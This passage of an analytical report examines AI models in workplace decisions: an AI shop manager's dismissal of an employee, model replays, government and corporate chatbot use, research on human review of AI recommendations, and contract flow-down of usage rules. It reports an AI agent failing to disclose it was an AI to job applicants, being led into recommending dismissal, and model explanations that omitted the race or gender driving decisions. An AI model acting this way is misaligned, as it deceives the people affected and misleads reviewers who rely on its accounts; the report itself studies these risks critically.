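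Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, but acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge". This understates the lab's role. The lab raised the question, hinted at an answer, rejected Luna's milder recommendation by supplying a missing fact, and made the final decision. Barmann got the impression that the lab's staff had led Luna to the decision. The case is good evidence that a current agent will recommend dismissing someone when its employer presents the grounds, but poor evidence that it would start the process itself.

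The lab's staff also reviewed a recommendation they had helped to produce. At Andon Market, the model first proposed the milder penalty, and the staff pressed it to reconsider. Developers who require human review presumably have the opposite case in mind, in which the reviewer might restrain the model.

#### Whether the employee had a warning

Accounts conflict on what Luna did about the lateness before August. The Next Web reports that it spent months giving progressively stronger warnings and arranging extra training, but took no contractual action. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, citing TIME, also describes escalating warnings. But The Star reports that Luna routinely forgave the employee. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs said in an earlier post that Luna and Mona had given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

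These accounts could all be accurate if they cover different periods, or if some reporters counted a friendly reminder as a warning. The written warning is harder to explain, because the lab's staff apparently had to tell Luna about it. Either Luna issued it and lost track of it, or someone at the lab issued it.

The difference matters a great deal to the employee. Someone with a written warning knows that their job is at risk, but someone whose boss has ignored eleven late arrivals could reasonably believe that punctuality isn't very important in this shop, and might have changed their behaviour had they known otherwise.

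#### Whether Luna was lenient

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, rejected the idea that the case shows that an AI boss is harsher than a human one. "We saw that a human boss would probably fire them much sooner," he said. This is plausible, since the employee was late for nearly three quarters of their shifts. Luna and Mona also approved all 26 leave requests they received.

But the lab doesn't seem to have given the same records to human managers, so the comparison rests on Petersson's judgment. Luna's leniency also came partly from losing the handbook, which makes it unreliable. An agent with a better memory might have issued the written warning after the third late arrival, as its rules required. The warning would have been stricter, but it would have given the employee a clearer chance to keep the job.

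Petersson doesn't expect the leniency to last. He told Inc. that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Luna's behavior in August therefore gives workers little assurance about how they will be treated later, because the employer can replace the model at any time.

Andon Labs has an interest in how the public sees this case. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, describes its business as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety they provide "a mirage". Barmann suspects the shop is mainly marketing. Still, the lab published several details that make its agent look forgetful and easily led, which a company interested only in promotion would have been tempted to leave out. A co-worker also confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires.

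### The same records with other models

Andon Labs replayed the episode with seven models, three times each. It also replayed Luna's later search for a replacement. The candidate Luna favoured had missed their first interview and may not have been qualified. TechFeed gives the following results.

| Question put to the models | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should the late employee go? | 3 for each of seven models | Four models recommended dismissal every time; GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
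| The same question, put to the older GPT-4o | Not given | Dismissal in 20% of runs |
| Should the shop hire the new candidate? | 21 | Yes in all 21 |
| The same, after a reminder of the dismissed employee's conduct | 21 | 18 wanted to check references first |
| The same, after a trial shift, with no referee reached | 21 | 17 still recommended hiring |

The first row matters most to an employee. With the same shop, handbook and record, the employee would probably have lost the job under four of the models and kept it under GPT-5.6 Terra. Andon Labs concluded that more capable models were more willing to dismiss employees, but GPT-5.6 Terra is a recent model and doesn't fit that pattern well. Three runs is also a very small sample. A model that recommended dismissal only 80% of the time would still do so in all three runs about half the time.

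The low figure for GPT-4o might be due to the sycophancy it is known for, as The Decoder's article suggests, though the experiment can't establish this. Sycophancy could also push a model the other way. The lab had asked whether the employee was "really the right fit", and a sycophantic model might agree with the doubt implied by that question. Replaying the episode with a neutral question would help separate the effect of the employee's record from the effect of the lab's wording.

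In the hiring replays, the models first treated the candidate's frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience, but after Andon Labs reminded them what the last employee had done, most wanted references. In the actual shop, Luna couldn't reach any of the candidate's referees, but it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. The lab then required at least one reference before any offer, and the candidate didn't get the job.

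These replays keep a real workplace record fixed and change the model, which makes them similar to the test that researchers have yet to run on performance reviews. But they cover only one employee and one applicant, and a sensible human manager would have found both cases fairly easy. They can't show how the models would treat a worker with a mixed record.

### The dismissal under Anthropic's rules

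The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy was in force when Luna recommended the dismissal. As Anthropic had explained the high-risk requirements, they didn't cover the recommendation, because it went to the lab's staff and not to a consumer. Even if the stricter wording of the review clause applied, people at the lab did review the decision, although The Next Web doesn't mention whether any of them had experience in personnel matters. The employee already knew that their manager was an AI.

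The dismissal therefore probably complied with the policy on either reading. The November 2026 text would clearly require review by a qualified person and disclosure to the employee.

The Next Web calls the hiring "the more troubling half" of the story, and the policy supports that view. In a phone interview, the model speaks directly to a member of the public, so both duties plausibly applied even under the 2025 version of the policy. Luna didn't always disclose that it was an AI, and The Next Web mentions no human review of the applicants it rejected. Those applicants were also easier to overlook than the dismissed employee, because newspapers rarely report on people who are turned down for shop jobs.

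### Federal workers' emails

In January 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, sent federal employees an email with the subject line "Fork in the Road". It offered them a deferred resignation, which they could accept by replying with the word "resign". In May, WIRED reported that members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency working at OPM had used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to classify the replies and work out how many people had accepted.

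This case tests the assumption that a developer has some idea of how people use its model. The materials WIRED saw indicated OPM ran Llama 2 on local machines, so Meta would have had no practical way to learn that its model was reading government employees' messages about leaving their jobs.

WIRED's report doesn't show that anything went wrong. Sorting replies is much simpler than rating people, and a count of acceptances doesn't determine what happens to any individual. The risk depends on what OPM did with each label. If the model classed "I will not resign" as an acceptance, the mistake would barely affect a total, but it could be serious if OPM used the label to process departures.

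A later email asked federal employees to list five things they had done the previous week. WIRED could not establish whether the agency used Llama on those answers, a use that would have been much closer to evaluating performance. The evidence for the first use is fairly good because it comes from internal materials journalists examined, but there is no public evidence that the model chose anyone for dismissal.

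### Krafton and the studio's leaders

In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind *Subnautica*, for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. In 2025, as the studio prepared to release a sequel, Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, worried about having to make this payment and asked ChatGPT for advice. That July, Krafton dismissed the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, and its two founders.

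The sellers sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes. In March 2026, after a trial, the court found that Krafton had dismissed the three without valid cause. It ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and extended the period in which the studio could earn the payment. The court also described how Kim had used ChatGPT to develop a strategy for taking control of the studio. ChatGPT's initial response was that the payment would be difficult to cancel.

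Kim reviewed every word of ChatGPT's output before acting on it, but this didn't protect the studio's leaders, because he was looking for a way to avoid paying them. Human review can catch a model's mistakes, but it does little to prevent harm that the reviewer wants. ChatGPT's initial caution didn't prevent the harm either, since Kim could ignore it and keep asking.

Of the three cases, this one offers the strongest evidence that a senior manager consulted a general-purpose model before dismissing people, because it rests on a court's findings. It is weaker evidence that the model made a difference, because Kim already wanted to avoid the payment before he opened the chatbot, and a determined executive could have found a similar plan without it.

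The Krafton case is also unusual because the studio's side had a possible $250 million at stake, enough to justify the long lawsuit that brought the chats into court. An employee who loses a bonus after a manager consults ChatGPT will rarely have the money to force the employer to hand over the conversation, or any reason to suspect that it exists. Court records are therefore likely to include more cases involving executives than shop assistants.

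### How workers respond to an AI manager

Andon Market's staff have given very different accounts of working for Luna. An employee whom Pirate Wires interviewed in the shop called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable. Ynetnews reports that other workers called working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". In The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, employees and Andon Labs describe the AI bosses in San Francisco and Stockholm as "kind, but sometimes dumb".

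All of these remarks come from a handful of people who took jobs in an experiment that had a human employer behind it and reporters covering it. Workers who depended on an agent for their rent might be less amused by its mistakes. A worker could also like a boss who rarely checks on them and still object to that boss having the power to dismiss them.

Research on Wikipedia gives a better idea of how people respond when a machine starts judging their work. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study of ClueBot, a program that looks for vandalism in Wikipedia's articles. It caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism. Unlike a spell-checker, it evaluated contributors' edits and sometimes overruled them. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders over whether to approve the bot.

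When the contributors pushed back, ClueBot's developers responded by refining its rules, limiting its authority and creating formal ways to challenge its judgments. Thatcher, who discussed the findings for the university, called the process "a bot-human-bot negotiation".

Employees usually have much less power to do this. Wikipedia's contributors are volunteers who can leave without losing their income, and they argued about ClueBot in public before its approval was decided. Most employees learn about a system after their employer has bought it, if they learn about it at all. ClueBot's mistakes were also easier to repair, because an editor can restore a deleted paragraph in seconds.

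Two of the changes would still suit a workplace. An employer could limit an agent to proposing written warnings and let employees contest the record before anyone considers dismissal. At Andon Market, these steps might have revealed much earlier that Luna had recorded only six of the seventeen late arrivals and had lost the rule it was supposed to apply.

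## Whether human review protects the worker

At Andon Market, the people who reviewed the model's recommendation pushed the model to make a harsher one, but developers who require human review expect it to restrain the model. Developers can't test every employer's rating scale, records and thresholds, so they rely on someone at the employer to catch the mistakes their tests miss.

### What "meaningfully review" means

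"Human review" can mean formal sign-off, in which a person approves the output before it takes effect. Clicking "approve all" on forty ratings counts as sign-off in this sense. The term can also mean that the reviewer has the power to overrule the model, whether or not they use it. The most demanding meaning is independent judgment, in which the reviewer looks at the evidence and forms their own view.

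An employer can have one of these without the others. A department head may be free to change any rating but never do so. A junior HR officer may read an employee's whole file and conclude that the model is wrong, but have no power to overrule it.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a recommendation and to have the authority to change it. Sign-off alone isn't enough, or the word "meaningfully" would add nothing. Anthropic also seems to want independent judgment, because another clause makes the reviewer responsible for the "accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision, and a reviewer can't vouch for a rating's accuracy without checking it against something.

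But the policy doesn't require the reviewer to open the underlying records, spend a minimum amount of time or write anything down. A manager could claim to have complied after reading the recommendation, finding it plausible and approving it. Anthropic's earlier wording, which ConductAtlas reproduces, was even weaker because it required a professional to "review" the decision but didn't mention authority to change it. OpenAI asks only for "human review", which sign-off alone might satisfy.

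### The argument for relying on review

A developer can argue that review makes repurposing safe even if nobody tested the model for the new task. On this view, the model only makes suggestions, and a person corrects the bad ones before they hurt anyone. Managers already handle other unreliable sources this way, such as references from former employers. The argument needs four premises:

1. The reviewer sees the evidence, and not only the model's account of it.
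2. The reviewer has the time and skill to judge that evidence.
3. The recommendation doesn't sway the reviewer's judgment.
4. The reviewer can overrule the model without paying a price for it.

If any one of these four assumptions is false, errors can get through. Some managers also told pollsters that they let AI decide alone, so human review does not protect their staff.

### What the reviewer sees

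For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. Nearly all felt in control of their hiring decisions and described the AI's work as low-level. But models were writing their job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and then summarising the interviews.

One recruiter puts AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. The full transcripts are available, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them", so the hiring manager relies mainly on the summaries. Anthropic's exclusion for internal summaries may mean that no one has to check them.

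Another recruiter said she didn't have to double-check whom her AI filter removed, because she trusted it. This is a bigger problem for applicants, since a person who reviews only the shortlist can't reconsider anyone the model left off it. The interviews show that recruiters can sincerely believe they make every decision while rarely looking at the original evidence. However, the sample was small, at 22 volunteers, and the interviews can't show how often the summaries or filters were wrong.

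A reviewer with little time might read the model's explanation instead. This is risky because Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations never included the race or gender that had changed its decisions, and Roy and colleagues found a new problem in the justification whenever an unauthorised request reversed a decision.

Roy and colleagues also checked 2,098 cases in which the model resisted the request and kept its decision. Only eight had a new problem in the justification. The explanations therefore went wrong mainly when someone had improperly changed the outcome, which is when a reviewer most needs them.

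### Time and skill

Employers adopt these tools largely to save time, and careful review uses up much of the time saved. Checking 200 performance ratings takes three hours and twenty minutes at one minute each, but about 67 hours if the reviewer spends twenty minutes on each employee's records. An employer that allows only an afternoon for review will get something close to automatic approval, whatever its policy requires.

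Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills needed to evaluate applicants. A recruiter who has always had a model write the interview summary may never learn what a good summary should include.

Experience doesn't guarantee good review either. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes research by Dell'Acqua on recruiters who worked with AI of differing quality. The more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". If it applies to managers, a more accurate model could make them worse at noticing its remaining mistakes. The model might still be worth having, but the employer shouldn't assume that review works as well as it did with a less accurate one.

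### How far recommendations sway people

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased AI when they screen résumés. The researchers analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 Americans recruited online. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status.

In each scenario, the participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. Every remaining answer therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

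Participants chose first without AI and then with three sets of simulated recommendations. One set was neutral, and another had a moderate bias based on preferences the researchers had measured in real language models. The third was severely biased and recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw biases that matched common stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

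| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants treated the groups about equally. With a moderately biased AI, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time in low-status jobs. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

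This is strong evidence that bias can pass through a reviewer, but it doesn't show that people will accept any recommendation. The candidates were equally good by design, so participants lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would catch an obvious mistake. Most participants also weren't professional recruiters. But real shortlists and layoff rankings contain many near-ties, where a small bias in the model determines who gets or keeps a job.

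Taking an implicit association test before making choices seemed to help. The test was a timed sorting task that measured how readily people connect race with social status. Participants who took it first made choices that were about 13% less stereotyped. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the researchers didn't show that the test made people less inclined to follow the AI. The test seems to have shifted choices away from stereotypes in general, so it could make the outcome more lopsided if a model's bias already ran against the stereotype.

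Participants who distrusted the AI were still influenced by it. Among those who called its recommendations poor, choices still shifted by about 45 percentage points when a severely biased AI favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by only 4 points when severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49 when it contradicted it. People may be able to resist a bias they recognise. If a model marks down employees whose managers write terse notes, a reviewer would have little chance of recognising the bias, because it doesn't match any familiar stereotype.

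Professionals with money at stake followed AI much less, but it still changed whom they chose. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked without AI, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both AIs were conventional statistical models, not language models, and participants knew which of the two they had.

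Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They favoured women when working alone, but that preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one.

An employer that measured only how often these reviewers disagreed with the AI would have thought them very independent. But the discriminatory grades shifted the overall result without determining every choice. Some of the disagreement also came from reviewers overruling the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred.

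### The price of overruling

Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

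In the experiment, participants' pay depended on how their chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by following the AI every time, even the discriminatory one. An employer that rewards reviewers only for results could create the same incentive to follow the AI.

Some employers also push their staff to use AI. A recruiter told Surati and colleagues that her company was making greater use of AI a corporate goal for the following year. Nobody told her to accept every output, but an employee with that goal may not want to be known for rejecting them. Fear of blame probably also discourages managers from overruling the software, because they can blame it if they accept a bad recommendation but have only their own judgment to point to if they reject a good one.

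Making it easy to overrule the model won't help a worker whose manager wants the harmful outcome, as Krafton's chief executive did.

### When people improve on the model, and when they don't

The best evidence that review can work comes from Kaya and Bogers, who analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The software recommended a list of candidates for each vacancy. The recruiter could look through the list or skip it, then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters who searched on their own produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and more deliberation made the lists fairer. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

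The recruiters chose whether to use the AI, often based on how difficult a vacancy looked, so some of the difference may come from the jobs rather than the AI. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Still, the data come from more than two years of real recruiting, not a laboratory study.

The working conditions at Jobindex may explain why its recruiters did so much better than the participants in Wilson's experiment. The software hid candidates' names, photos and genders. The recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and used their own judgment to find people to contact, with the AI as one source of names. A manager who receives a single suggested rating and an "accept" button has the very different task of approving a finished decision.

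Removing the model wouldn't make decisions fair. Kaya and Bogers cite a study of a recruitment platform in which people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters than other citizens did. A fair comparison is therefore between a manager using a model and the same manager without one.

There is also evidence that managers who overrule a good hiring test make worse hires. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could still hire people whom the test ranked lower. Managers who appeared to make more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when their applicant pools were similar. If managers had mainly been acting on things the test couldn't measure, such as how someone came across in person, their exceptions should have turned out better.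 The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test out of bias or error.

This is a serious objection to treating every override as a safeguard, but it applies to general-purpose models only if their recommendations are about as good as that test's. The firms could compare test results with how long people stayed, but a manager who asks a chatbot for a rating usually has no such data. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, similarly argues that the finding doesn't establish that a language model's assessment is valid, or that less human discretion is always better.

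AI assessments can contain information that a reviewer would otherwise lack. *Better Together* (2025) found that adding AI ratings of interviews to résumés improved predictions about technical candidates. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the score rose by 0.18 for junior candidates and 0.08 for others. A reviewer who routinely ignored such ratings would lose useful evidence. Whether an override helps depends on who is right more often when the reviewer and the model disagree, which an employer can learn only by measuring.

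### What is left after review

Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations about employees and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors leaves 15, so the share of wrong decisions falls from 10% to 7.5%. A reviewer who catches three quarters leaves 5, so the share falls to 2.5%.

Reviewers can also overrule good recommendations. Let *N* be the number of recommendations, *E* the number of errors, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly overrule. If every caught error leads to a good decision and every wrongful override to a bad one, then

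wrong decisions after review = *E*(1 − *c*) + *f*(*N* − *E*)

If both reviewers wrongly overrule 5% of the 180 correct recommendations, each adds nine new errors.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors missed | New errors | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches a quarter | 5 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Catches three quarters | 15 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The employees are worse off with the weaker reviewer than with no review. This reviewer helps overall only if they wrongly overrule fewer than 5 of the 180 correct recommendations, or about 2.8%. The better reviewer can wrongly overrule up to 15, or about 8.3%, without doing harm overall.

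The weaker reviewer changes 14 recommendations, which could look like diligence in an audit. A reviewer who corrected 14 errors and introduced none would have the same count. An employer therefore can't judge whether its review works from the override rate, or from a log showing that a manager approved every decision.

To estimate the catch rate, an employer would need to keep these records:

1. The model's original recommendation, saved before anyone edits it, with the prompt and the model's version.
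2. The evidence that the model received, and a log of which original records the reviewer opened.
3. For a sample of cases, the reviewer's own rating, entered before they see the model's.
4. The final decision and the reason for any change.
5. For a random sample, a second assessment by someone who sees the evidence but neither the recommendation nor the decision.

Without the second assessment, the employer knows about the errors the reviewer caught but not the ones the reviewer missed, so it can't calculate the share caught. The sample must include recommendations that the reviewer accepted, because those contain the missed errors.

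Roy and colleagues add that the records should separate judgments about the evidence from authorised exceptions. If HR waives a requirement, the file shouldn't show that the candidate met it, or a later auditor may confuse deliberate choices with errors.

It is hard to judge a reviewer from a small sample. A random check of 50 of the 200 cases would include about five of the model's errors. A reviewer who normally catches a quarter of errors would catch at least three of those five about one time in ten, and could easily be mistaken for a good reviewer. An employer could get more data by planting known mistakes in fictitious files, which would test reviewers without putting a real employee's job at risk.

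It could then share the results with the reviewers. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Most managers otherwise get one-sided feedback, because they may eventually discover that they kept or hired the wrong person but rarely learn how someone they dismissed or rejected would have done.

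## How restrictions pass down the chain of contracts

Developers require human review by contract, but the contract is often with a vendor rather than the employer. A flow-down is a contract duty to impose the same restrictions on the next party in the supply chain. Construction companies use flow-downs to hold subcontractors to the safety rules in the main contract. A developer could use them to require employers to have a person review every dismissal.

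Suppose a retailer dismisses a cashier on the recommendation of its HR software. The vendor built the software on Claude and gets the model through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before the retailer acts on it. That rule has to pass through five links before it affects the cashier.

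| Link | Document that should carry the rule | Who has to accept it | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usage policy, as part of the commercial terms | The vendor | The developer, if it can see the text |
| Cloud company | The developer's terms and the cloud company's own AI policy | The vendor | The cloud company, through automated checks |
| HR software vendor | Customer contract and product instructions | The retailer | The vendor, if its product logs how managers approve recommendations |
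| Employer | HR policy and managers' training | The manager | HR staff who compare the recommendation with the dismissal file |
| Manager | Record of the dismissal | Nobody else | The cashier, who knows whether anyone asked for their side |

A contract normally binds only the parties to it. Anthropic addresses its usage policy to everyone who sends text to Claude, including people who do so through a vendor's product. But a store manager who has never agreed to the policy has made no promise to Anthropic. Anthropic has to hold the vendor responsible and hope that the vendor holds the retailer responsible.

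### What the vendor promises the developer

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Customer and its Users" may use Claude only in compliance with the usage policy. The vendor is the customer, and its users include the retailer and the store manager. The vendor is therefore responsible for a dismissal that nobody reviewed, even though it took no part in the decision.

OpenAI's rule is similar. In its May 2025 services agreement, business customers promise not to break OpenAI's policies and not to "permit End Users" to break them. An end user is anyone who uses the customer's application. A newer agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. It probably includes the same promise, because an April 2026 version for US government customers repeats the promise word for word.

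Neither clause is a strict flow-down, because the vendor has to prevent breaches but doesn't have to put any particular term in its contract with the retailer. Both developers have stricter clauses on other subjects. Anthropic's customers must tell their users that factual claims in Claude's output need independent checking. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers who create synthetic voices must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and must "require End Users to comply" with the same rule. OpenAI could have written a similar clause about reviewing dismissals.

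A good reason to leave the method to the vendor is that it could design its software to hold each dismissal letter until a named person has opened the employee's records. That would probably do more than a clause that few managers read. But the developers' wording also allows a vendor to do nothing and wait to see whether anyone notices a breach.

Anthropic's earlier terms for Claude on Bedrock, a copy of which the software company Contrast Security has hosted, required customers only to use "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply. The current terms don't have that qualification, so a vendor whose users break the rules can be in breach even if it tried hard to make them comply.

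The vendor also has a financial reason to pass the rule on. If the cashier sued Anthropic over a use that broke the usage policy, the vendor would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. Anthropic's usual cap on liability doesn't apply to this promise, which is called an indemnity. OpenAI's 2025 indemnity is wider and covers any outside claim related to the customer's application, even if no one broke a rule. A sensible vendor would want the same promise from the retailer. However, a dismissed cashier is much more likely to sue the retailer than the developer of a model they may never have heard of, and a claim against the retailer alone doesn't trigger the vendor's indemnity.

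### What the cloud company adds

Anthropic remains part of the chain when a company buys Claude through a cloud provider. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its own models there, and anyone who uses them agrees to Anthropic's terms. The version of those terms that AWS reproduces, from August 2025, requires users to follow the usage policy.

Accepting a model developer's restrictions takes little effort. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that customers could use most developers' models immediately, but that Anthropic still required a one-time usage form. The person who completes the form may well be an engineer with no role in designing the HR features. A vendor could also complete it when its product only drafts job advertisements, then add dismissal recommendations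 a year later.

The AWS Responsible AI Policy (AWS, 2025) also requires customers who use AI for consequential decisions, including "decisions to hire or terminate employees", to assess the risks and have "appropriate human oversight". This is vaguer than Anthropic's rule, and it doesn't require the overseer to be qualified, to have the authority to change the recommendation or to look at it before the dismissal. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the cashier about the AI. But AWS does require testing and other safeguards suited to the use, which Anthropic's employment rules do not.

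The vendor has to follow both sets of rules. Its lawyers might read the AWS policy, conclude that a monthly dashboard is appropriate oversight, and require only that in the retailer's contract. The vendor could then be in breach of its own contract even if the retailer fully complied with the one it signed.

The developers' documents also vary in how firmly they require human review. Anthropic's commercial terms leave the customer to evaluate "where human review is appropriate", although its usage policy requires it for a dismissal. OpenAI's usage policies require human review of high-stakes actions, but its service terms call for oversight "appropriate to the task" from people who use its agents. An employer can comply with both the strict and the loose versions, but someone who reads only the loose one will wrongly think that human review is left to their judgment.

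For some other models on Bedrock, any review requirement comes mainly from the AWS policy. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models itself and refers customers to their licence files. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use them for. The AWS policy would still require a retailer that used one on Bedrock to have appropriate oversight of its dismissals. If the retailer downloaded the same model and ran it on its own computers, none of these contracts would require any review.

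### From the vendor to the store manager

To pass Anthropic's rule on to the retailer in full, the vendor's contract would have to list the decisions that need review and repeat each of Anthropic's conditions. Suppose the contract instead makes the retailer "responsible for all employment decisions and for compliance with applicable law". This gives the vendor some protection if the retailer breaks the law. But if local law doesn't require a review, a retailer that dismisses the cashier without one may still comply with the contract.

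Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep the wording lenient, because a vendor that forces managers to review each case carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The retailer then has to turn its contract into instructions, because the manager probably won't see the contract. This gap between the contract and the person using the model is especially clear when the customer is a government agency. The reseller Carahsoft publishes a version of OpenAI's services agreement for US government customers. It binds the government as customer and end user, but not a government employee "in his or her personal capacity". If a supervisor ignores the review rule, the agency is responsible to OpenAI, and only the agency's own rules can bind the supervisor.

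Employers are also in the best position to notice a breach. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, may be able to read staff conversations and usage logs, and to suspend accounts. An HR department could compare those conversations with its dismissal files and ask the managers what they checked. But if the company itself decided to skip the review to save money, the people with access to the logs have little reason to report it.

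### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for any "model-access intermediary platform" or other service that lets third parties use its models directly. A company that sells access to many developers' models through a single account would be a clear example. Before such a company's customers send any requests, OpenAI can now ask how the company will enforce the usage policies.

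Using OpenAI's models to power an application's features isn't enough to bring the application under the rule. HR software with a button that drafts appraisals is therefore exempt, and so is software that recommends whom to dismiss. An HR product with an open chat window is harder to classify, because a manager could use it for almost anything, as they would ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't specify how much freedom users need before their access counts as direct.

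OpenAI used to check applications too. Its changelog mentions an "App Review" process from early 2022. That October, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications. It replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring for violations.

The exemption is understandable, since OpenAI would otherwise have to review a huge number of products, most of them harmless. A new intermediary can also give thousands of unknown customers access at once, while an HR vendor's product has a known purpose. But that known purpose would also make a review useful, because OpenAI could ask the vendor to show the screen on which a manager approves a dismissal. OpenAI would learn more from that screen than from months of the requests its product sends.

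### Old copies and old versions

Companies sometimes save a copy of a developer's policy for their customers or their own records. Databricks, for example, keeps a copy of OpenAI's usage policies from 7 November 2025 in its documentation. The copy was accurate then, but OpenAI replaced that version in November 2026. A customer who relied on the copy today would miss the change from "decisions" to "actions" in the rule on human review.

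Databricks may have kept the old copy as a record, and an old copy can still be the one that applies to a customer, so this doesn't show that Databricks has misled anyone. Under OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, the policies that apply to a customer are those in effect when it last signed the agreement, placed an order or renewed. The 2026 government version has the same definition. An employer that signed a one-year order in early October 2026 could keep the old wording until October 2027, whatever OpenAI's website shows.

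The 2025 agreement is less clear for customers who ordered through an automatic web page. Under one clause, policy updates take effect after notice or when OpenAI posts them, except for orders that both sides signed. The definition doesn't distinguish between signed and unsigned orders. If the agreement's documents conflict, the customer's order form ranks first and the usage policies rank last, so a large employer with enough bargaining power could negotiate an order form that overrides the review rule.

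Anthropic's terms are simpler. They incorporate the usage policy by reference, and Anthropic can update them with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes. The new employment rules should therefore bind existing customers without anyone signing again, but a store manager whose training slides quote the 2025 version will not see them.

### Personal accounts

A manager who uses a personal ChatGPT account contracts directly with OpenAI, so the employer isn't a party and the vendor's terms don't apply. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid any use of the output for employment decisions, but the manager is the only person at the company who has agreed to them, and probably hasn't read them.

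The employer can recover some control if the manager signed up with a work email address. OpenAI may move such an account into the organisation's business account after giving notice, and an administrator can then read its contents or restrict it. The employer has no such control over an account under a private email address. It can forbid staff to use one for personnel matters, but it would have to detect violations by other means, such as monitoring work computers, which raises privacy problems.

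OpenAI is in a better position here than with HR software, because it could search the conversations for managers who ask whom to dismiss. But it would have to distinguish them from managers who are asking how dismissals work, writing a novel or practising for a difficult conversation.

### What the records can show

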